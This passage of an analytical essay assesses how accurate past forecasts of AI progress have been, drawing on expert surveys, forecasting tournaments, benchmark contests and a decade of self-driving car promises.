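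Armstrong and Sotala also thought the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions meant that expertise added nothing, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. A different column recorded how each person had arrived at a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as "expert", so their "non-experts" included experts who had given a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

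Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, using a slightly wider range of 10 to 25 years ahead. That range contained 54 per cent of predictions from researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47 per cent from futurists, 27 per cent from other AI researchers and 13 per cent from everyone else. The clustering therefore remained after the correction, but it is much stronger among people who focus on general AI. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away (23 per cent) as one 10 to 25 years away.

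Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the fifteen that had already failed, because the distances in the failed predictions looked much like those in the whole set. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person says "ten years", another "twenty" and another "thirty", and that AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2010. By then, three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction have failed, so ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. If the failed predictions do look like the whole set, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

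### Predictions before and after 2000

A direct comparison of old and new predictions avoids that problem. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey medians and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and added a few that the collectors had missed. That left 65 predictions, which Muehlhauser sorted by author.

The predicted distance to AI hardly changed over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until AI was 0.13. AI Impacts also compared the share of people who expected AI within any given number of years, before and after 2000. The largest gap was about 15 percentage points, which could easily arise by chance. This fits the constant-distance view, but it is a weak test across phases because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another and very few come from the winters.

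The six predictions from before 1980 are the exception, since all had distances shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. So distances were probably shorter in the early boom, as we would expect if forecasts follow funding.

The calculation overstates the case, though, because it treats the six as independent, and the early AI researchers were a small circle who read and argued with one another. The six also chose to make their forecasts public, which may have favored optimists. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade. Respondents to the 1972 survey were less optimistic than the six, which suggests that the boldest people of the period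 were the ones who published dates.

### The same 32 milestones, six years apart

Surveys that repeat the same questions are a much better test. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-seller, would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In the summer of 2022 she put the same questions to about 740 researchers from the same conferences, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016.

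Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 answers for AI Impacts. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the milestones by February 2023, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore found that the score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had placed every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had placed every milestone 1.5 times closer, so they had judged the overall pace about right.

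The respondents were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, and so gave each of the 32 a 31 per cent chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Levermore found that progress had been faster than respondents expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled out.

Alexander also found no bias toward early or late dates in the 2016 answers. By his count, the respondents' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The 2022 answers looked far worse, since nine milestones arrived earlier than the median respondent had expected and none arrived later.

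That second count makes the change look bigger than it was. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander was counting in 2023, so he could have found milestones that arrived early but none that were late. Transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video also appear as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in the one for 2022. Grading them consistently would give either eleven early arrivals for 2022 or only four for 2016.

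But the 2022 respondents did badly even allowing for this. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving as early as they did. With 32 milestones, well-calibrated forecasters should see about three such surprises at most. Some of the milestones had been met before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 the median respondent expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That assumption can't explain the errors on five more milestones, which ChatGPT met three months after the survey. The median respondent had placed those between four and ten years away.

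Alexander thinks constant-distance forecasting may explain why similar researchers did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had named the same number of years away each time, and not at all if they had named the same dates. He concludes that they were about halfway between these patterns.

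But few milestones moved by three years. According to his figures, twelve of the 32 dates moved by five years or more, roughly as the constant-distance view predicts. Eight moved by exactly one year, and five moved earlier. Round numbers explain much of this. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the milestones, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them. Changing an answer from "ten years" in 2016 to "five years" in 2022 moves the date by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. Respondents seem to have chosen from a few round numbers, repeating the same number for some tasks and choosing a smaller one for others because they noticed the progress.

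The next survey, in the autumn of 2023, goes against the constant-distance view. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the expected dates for the same 32 tasks had moved one year earlier on average since 2022. If forecasters had named the same distance as before, the dates would have moved one year later. Investment was falling at the time, so funding doesn't explain the change either. The respondents had just seen the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

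### Mathematics arrives early

The constant-distance view also fails for the hardest tasks between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, 50 years ahead. By 2022 the median was 2037, 15 years ahead. The median date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027, or from 35 years ahead to five.

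Even the revised dates were too late. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If 2026 counts as the year AI reached research-level mathematics, the signed error is −40 years for the 2016 survey and −11 for the 2022 survey.

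AI that can settle open research problems can almost certainly also match the best Putnam competitors, who solve problems with known answers. If so, the 2016 median was at least 25 years too late and the 2022 median at least one. This makes a large difference to the 2016 survey's reputation. Levermore and Alexander graded it in 2023, when AI had met neither mathematics milestone and the survey's median dates for them were still decades away. Fifteen of its median dates also fell in 2026, so anyone grading it now would have far more evidence.

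The surveys after 2022 did no better on mathematics. In 2023 respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, in 2045, and to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, in 2050. (Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently from Alexander, which may account for some of the change from 2037 to 2045.) In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and Todd gives their median date for solving a long-standing problem of this kind as about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem less than two years after that survey.

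The 2024 forecast fits Platt's law almost exactly. If that solution is correct, the median respondent placed the event thirty years ahead just before it happened, for a signed error of about −28 years. Someone who always says "thirty years" can't undershoot by more than thirty, so this error is close to the largest possible. The forecast was also made during a boom, when forecasts should overshoot if they follow funding. Experts disagreed widely, though. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

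### The moving date for human-level AI

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, but we can compare how far ahead the predicted dates are. Each date in the table is the one by which a survey's respondents, taken together, gave an even chance of success.

| Survey | Date | Years ahead | What machines must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | About 27 | Most professions, as well as a typical person |
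| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 2019 | 2060 | 41 | Every or almost every task people can do |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 38 | Same as 2016 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 24 | Same as 2016 |

The three surveys by Grace and colleagues are the most comparable. The forecast date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. If respondents had kept to the 45 years they gave in 2016, the date would have been 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. Until 2022, they behaved more like people with a fixed date in mind.

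The 2019 survey, by a separate team, contains a hint of the opposite. Some of its respondents had also answered in 2016, and in those three years their combined date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. But there were few of them, and the change was not statistically significant.

These movements are hard to interpret because the dates depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, then, the date for tasks moved a year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Depending on the question chosen, the surveys could be used to support constant distances, fixed dates or growing pessimism. Both dates moved much earlier in 2023, so that shift is more believable than the previous ones.

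Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 some respondents named the year by which human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues give both forms equal weight in every survey, so the difference shouldn't distort comparisons between their own results, though it could easily distort a comparison with someone else's survey.

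The choice of statistical method could also affect the result. Each respondent gives only three points, so an analyst has to fit a curve to them and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For the 2016 survey, Levermore gives a date of 2056 and Grace and colleagues give 2061. That five-year difference is nearly as large as the six-year shift that constant distances would have produced by 2022.

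The pool of respondents also changed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers drew on six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. But respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a change in the mix of countries could move the result without anyone changing their mind.

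*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a more recent figure, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. For superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, the median was 2047. The experts' date is 24 years ahead, the same distance as in the 2023 survey, but this is probably a coincidence, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work and the date assumes that the event happens this century. Including the chance that it doesn't, the year by which the event is as likely as not would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

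Metaculus forecasts have moved too much for the constant-distance view to explain. Alexander followed a question about when an AI would be able to pass a college entrance exam, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. The community's date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and then moved back by about 15 years for no clear reason. It dropped steeply again around April 2022, when Google published results for a larger model, PaLM. Forecasters commented that the results confirmed the trend of models improving as their makers used more computing power. Investment fell that year, and the public paid little attention to PaLM. The date hardly moved when ChatGPT came out a few months later and the public got excited.

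## The case that the current boom has been underestimated

Forecasters who change their dates after every major release may still be changing them too little. Todd argues that almost everyone has made this mistake in recent years. On this view, the boom since 2021 reverses the pattern of the 1960s, because money has been plentiful for most of the period but people have mostly expected less progress than they got. Moving these forecasts later because of the boom would have made most of them less accurate.

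The evidence for this view is less selective than the evidence from earlier booms, which depends on which quotations newspapers and historians happened to keep. In the current boom, forecasters gave numbers for fixed dates under written rules, and organisers graded all the answers. But this record covers only about five years, and most of it concerns one technology, the large language model.

### A contest on four benchmarks

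In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four standard tests, or benchmarks, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks measure how well programs recognise what happens in short videos and classify images altered to mislead them.

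| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 points |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 points |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance.

Luck explains part of the MATH result. The record stood at about 7 per cent until the last day that counted, when Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been about six points too high.

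The errors for later years don't depend on a single day. In 2021 the participants expected a MATH score of 21 per cent by June 2023, 31 per cent by June 2024 and 52 per cent by June 2025. The highest score had reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023 and could only rise after that, so the forecasts were too low by 48.6 percentage points for 2023, at least 38.6 for 2024 and at least 17.6 for 2025.

Steinhardt wondered whether the participants had not tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark. The platform also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But better pay and better forecasters had not removed the error. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without the platform's limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score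 would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

Some forecasters did much better in the second round, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In July 2022 he had published his own forecasts for the following June. He slightly overestimated the MATH result, which fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus was about as accurate. The Hypermind participants again put MMLU far too low, although they had a month longer than either Steinhardt or Metaculus. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median was below what someone could probably reach by combining two existing systems. One participant suspected that the site's display of current scores had pulled the predictions of less informed forecasters towards those scores.

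Steinhardt's notes on his own reasoning suggest another cause of undershoots. He had listed several changes that might raise the MATH score and assumed that only some would happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that newer models would train on more data. He hadn't considered that the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva, an omission that helped offset the other mistakes. A forecaster who treats each possible improvement as doubtful and overlooks others will tend to undershoot when many people are working on the problem at once.

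### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger and more formal. Between June and October 2022, its organisers asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute), the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

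Four of the answers were about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each outcome that occurred, using figures from *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute). QuALITY is a reading comprehension test. The last outcome is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

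| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent gives a Brier score of about 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6 per cent gives 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. All three test scores were well above what participants had expected.

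The superforecasters' final forecasts were too low, even though they had an unusually clear warning. They submitted forecasts in two stages, and Minerva appeared near the end of the first. Steinhardt found that in the first stage they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024. The record passed that level by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, and one participant cited the first round of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

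These four results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Better language models raised the scores on all three written benchmarks, and two of those were the ones that had surprised people in Steinhardt's contest. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all the questions.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain why they underestimated progress in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, far less than the 0.32 million expected by the median superforecaster and the 0.60 million expected by the median expert.

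The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that the AI experts did better because they knew more. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which led to smaller errors on AI but larger ones on hydrogen and carbon capture. People who work on a technology may usually be optimistic about it, and AI may be the field where that optimism was justified.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Much of that rule's success came from variables that change slowly and events that were unlikely to happen. The rule wouldn't have reliably predicted progress on MATH, where the record had barely moved in the ten months before it jumped by more than 40 points.

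### A standing panel of experts

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month. The panel includes more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, as well as about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*). Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The experts' forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, and AI had reached the level they expected in 2030 five years early.

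The test was small, though. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set held only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three, and a few easier problems in the set could have made that error much smaller or larger.

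In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast AI time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the longest software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and three among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had already passed the public's forecast and made about five-sixths of the gain that experts expected by December. The experts' forecast will be right only if the record hardly rises for the rest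 of the year.

The panel's largest surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimates were 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040 (*Wave 2*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Experts who gave low probabilities noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also thought current AI couldn't produce the new concepts a solution would need.

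AI produced solutions to two of the problems within 15 months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

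The official scores will not reflect how surprising this was. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute), Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only a 2 per cent chance for 2027, although he gave 40 per cent for 2030. Since the solutions date from late 2026, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the median expert's forecast of 10 per cent will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the institute accepts either solution by 2030, the median forecast of 20 per cent for that year will score 0.64. But the institute took more than seven years to award its only previous prize, so even the 2030 forecast could score well.

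The panel's results so far have the same limitation as Alexander's early count of the 2022 survey, because forecasts of too much progress can't be proven wrong until their target dates arrive. The LiveCodeBench miss will still be a miss in December, but it is too early to say how common such misses are. The later surveys in 2026 don't help, because neither included benchmark forecasts. The ninth, in May and June, covered major risks from AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), and the tenth, in June and July, covered health, wealth and happiness (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

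The panel's members have meanwhile raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI on a ten-point scale of technological importance in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. The average rose by 0.20 points among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower.

### Forecasters who came close

The best evidence against the view that forecasts have generally been too low comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the answers.

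Three of the survey's five benchmarks test skills that AI research uses. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, and Cybench contains tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. OSWorld tests simple tasks on a desktop computer, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

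| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
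| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | +1.4 points |

These forecasts are much better than those in the 2021 contest. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. Respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Their 80 per cent ranges for benchmarks contained the result between 70 and 87 per cent of the time.

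But on balance, the forecasts in the table were still too low. Epoch AI first described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, when the best known score was 66.3 per cent, but a later correction doubled the gap. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher.

The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. About a third of the respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record score from 2 per cent to about 24 per cent. Their median was roughly 30 per cent below the final score, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 per cent too high. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. The o3 announcement can explain the difference between the two groups, but a change in funding can't, because they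 answered only weeks apart.

Revenue exceeded expectations by the most, partly because the organisers' starting figure used an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8 times. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

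Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers: 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models' ability to act on their own, and 30 per cent for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50 per cent" every time, although three events are too few to judge accuracy with much confidence.

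Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the median date in any of the large surveys of AI researchers. If people with such high expectations were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, a typical researcher would probably have forecast too low on both. Within the group, however, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

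AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project), the survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Nobody can score it properly until the year ends.

Some individual forecasts give an early indication. In August, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, graded her January forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about 24 hours half the time, up from about five hours. By early March she considered that forecast clearly too low. For each of five kinds of activity, she had also named an easier task that she gave an 80 per cent chance of happening in 2026 and a harder one that she gave a 20 per cent chance.

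She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of schedule. Several systems had earned perfect marks at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions, though people doubted that the agents could write up the results well enough for a leading journal. Video and event organising were roughly on schedule.

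Counting the tasks gives a less dramatic result. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten by the end of December. By mid-August she considered two met, one probably met, and one met "in spirit". With more than four months left, a count of four suggests that she underestimated progress modestly at most, while a count of two would suggest that she was about right.

### The same error at the peak and in the slump

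Steinhardt ran his contest in 2021, when corporate investment in AI reached its pre-slump peak, and the tournament took place in 2022, when investment fell. Forecasters in both underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in the summer of 2022 also expected several milestones years later than they arrived.

The forecasts rose while investment fell. In August 2021, Hypermind participants expected a MATH score of 31 per cent by June 2024. In the autumn of 2022, the median expert in the tournament expected 80 per cent in 2024. The forecasters were different, and the target dates may have differed by some months, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 49 points. Minerva appeared between the two forecasts, and it seems to have affected expectations far more than the fall in investment did.

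The participants in the 2022 tournament may not have known they were in a slump. The latest full year, 2021, had been a record, so a classification based only on what was public at the time would put the tournament in a boom. The clearest example of a forecast from a downturn would then be the AI Impacts survey from the autumn of 2023, whose respondents placed research-level mathematics about two decades too late. Under either classification, forecasters underestimated progress in both the boom and the slump.

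This is good evidence against the claim that booms make forecasts too high, at least for forecasts of this kind. It is weaker evidence that funding has no effect, because the same surprise affected the forecasts from 2021, 2022 and 2023. Language models improved faster than most people expected, so any forecast made shortly before would have been too low. Before this surprise, a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress.

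### Whether benchmarks exaggerate progress

Sceptics can reply that these exercises were almost bound to produce forecasts that were too low, because organisers choose tests on which AI does badly. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The record was 6.9 per cent and the forecast was 12.7, so the forecast could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low.

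This is a good reason not to average the sizes of the errors, since a few large undershoots will outweigh many small overshoots. But it doesn't explain why the undershoots were also more frequent. Forecasters knew the starting scores, and a well-placed median should be too high about as often as it is too low. They also had precedents such as LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3 per cent to 49 per cent within a year of its introduction. Forecasters who allowed for such jumps could have made higher forecasts, as the AI Digest respondents later did.

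A more serious objection is that a rising score may mean little outside the test. Companies train their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, and some employ people for that purpose. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research, and that a model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer without a proper argument. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. Cotra similarly admits that she chose her own milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

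This objection now has little force in mathematics. Mathematicians did not pose the Riemann hypothesis to test computers, and a proof's value does not depend on its author's test scores. Laboratory revenue isn't a test score either, and forecasters underestimated it by almost half, although it measures what customers will pay for AI rather than how capable AI is.

The objection is stronger in other areas. In 2021 forecasters overestimated progress on altered images, the only benchmark in Steinhardt's contest that tested whether a system could withstand attempts to fool it. Forecasters have underestimated progress most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on millions of attempts. They have underestimated it less, and perhaps not at all, in work that depends on judgement and on dealing with other people. Cotra gave AI a 20 per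 cent chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests by the end of 2026, including the venue, caterers and seating plan. In August she thought it was still a long way off.

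## Company promises and the self-driving car cycle

Forecasters in the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament answered questions that other people had written, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy. Executives choose what to predict, and they often gain from being believed long before anyone can check whether they were right. If executives promise too much in both booms and funding winters while other forecasters don't, forecast errors depend more on who makes the forecast than on whether funding is plentiful.

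Self-driving cars are a good test of this because the industry has gone through a boom, a slump and a recovery since about 2015, and many of its promises came with dates.

### Ten years of robotaxi promises

Hiltzik's January 2024 newspaper column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, reports that in 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Musk said a million self-driving Tesla taxis would be on the road by the end of 2020, but there were none by then.

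These promises were typical of the industry. In 2017 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, copied a list of executives' predictions from a website about driverless cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) counted 17 of the 23 predictions as due by the end of 2021 and found that none had come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) used a list of 20, of which 18 were due, and again found no successes. His strict definition of "self-driving" rules out help from remote staff. Under a looser definition, some of the failures would probably count as successes, but they would still be late.

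General Motors had been making such promises for much longer. At the 1939 World's Fair it promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair. An AI boom can't explain the first promise, because AI did not yet exist as a field.

The slump came in stages. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had been the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service late that year and ended it in December 2024.

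Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept going. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By 1 September 2026 it was running a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that by the end of October the company was in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next. In California it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

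In mid-2025 Musk said Tesla's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). In October 2025 he promised 500 cars in Austin by December, and in November he changed this to doubling a fleet of about 30. Tesla is far behind Waymo. By July 2026 paying customers had travelled 380,000 miles in Tesla robotaxis without a safety monitor on board, while Waymo had passed 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March. Tesla had 34 cars for its whole Houston service area in October, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026).

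The table compares forecasts by the phase of the self-driving industry in which they were made. The industry's cycle differs from that of AI investment as a whole, which peaked in 2021, after Uber had left self-driving.

| Phase | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | Musk, 2015: a fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 | Missed by about seven years or more |
| Boom | Ford, 2016: driverless ride-hailing by 2021 | Never launched |
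| Boom | General Motors, 2017: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Missed |
| Boom | Brooks, 2018: robotaxis as flexible as ordinary taxis, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Boom | Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | None |
| Slump | Brooks, 2022: progress slower than he had expected in 2018 | Waymo in 15 US cities by October 2026 |
| Recovery | Musk, 2025: half the US population by the end of 2025 | A small service in Austin |
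| Recovery | Waymo, 2025: 10 US cities in total by the end of 2026 | 15 by late October |
| Recovery | Waymo, February 2026: more than 20 additional cities in 2026 | Nine more in the US by late October |

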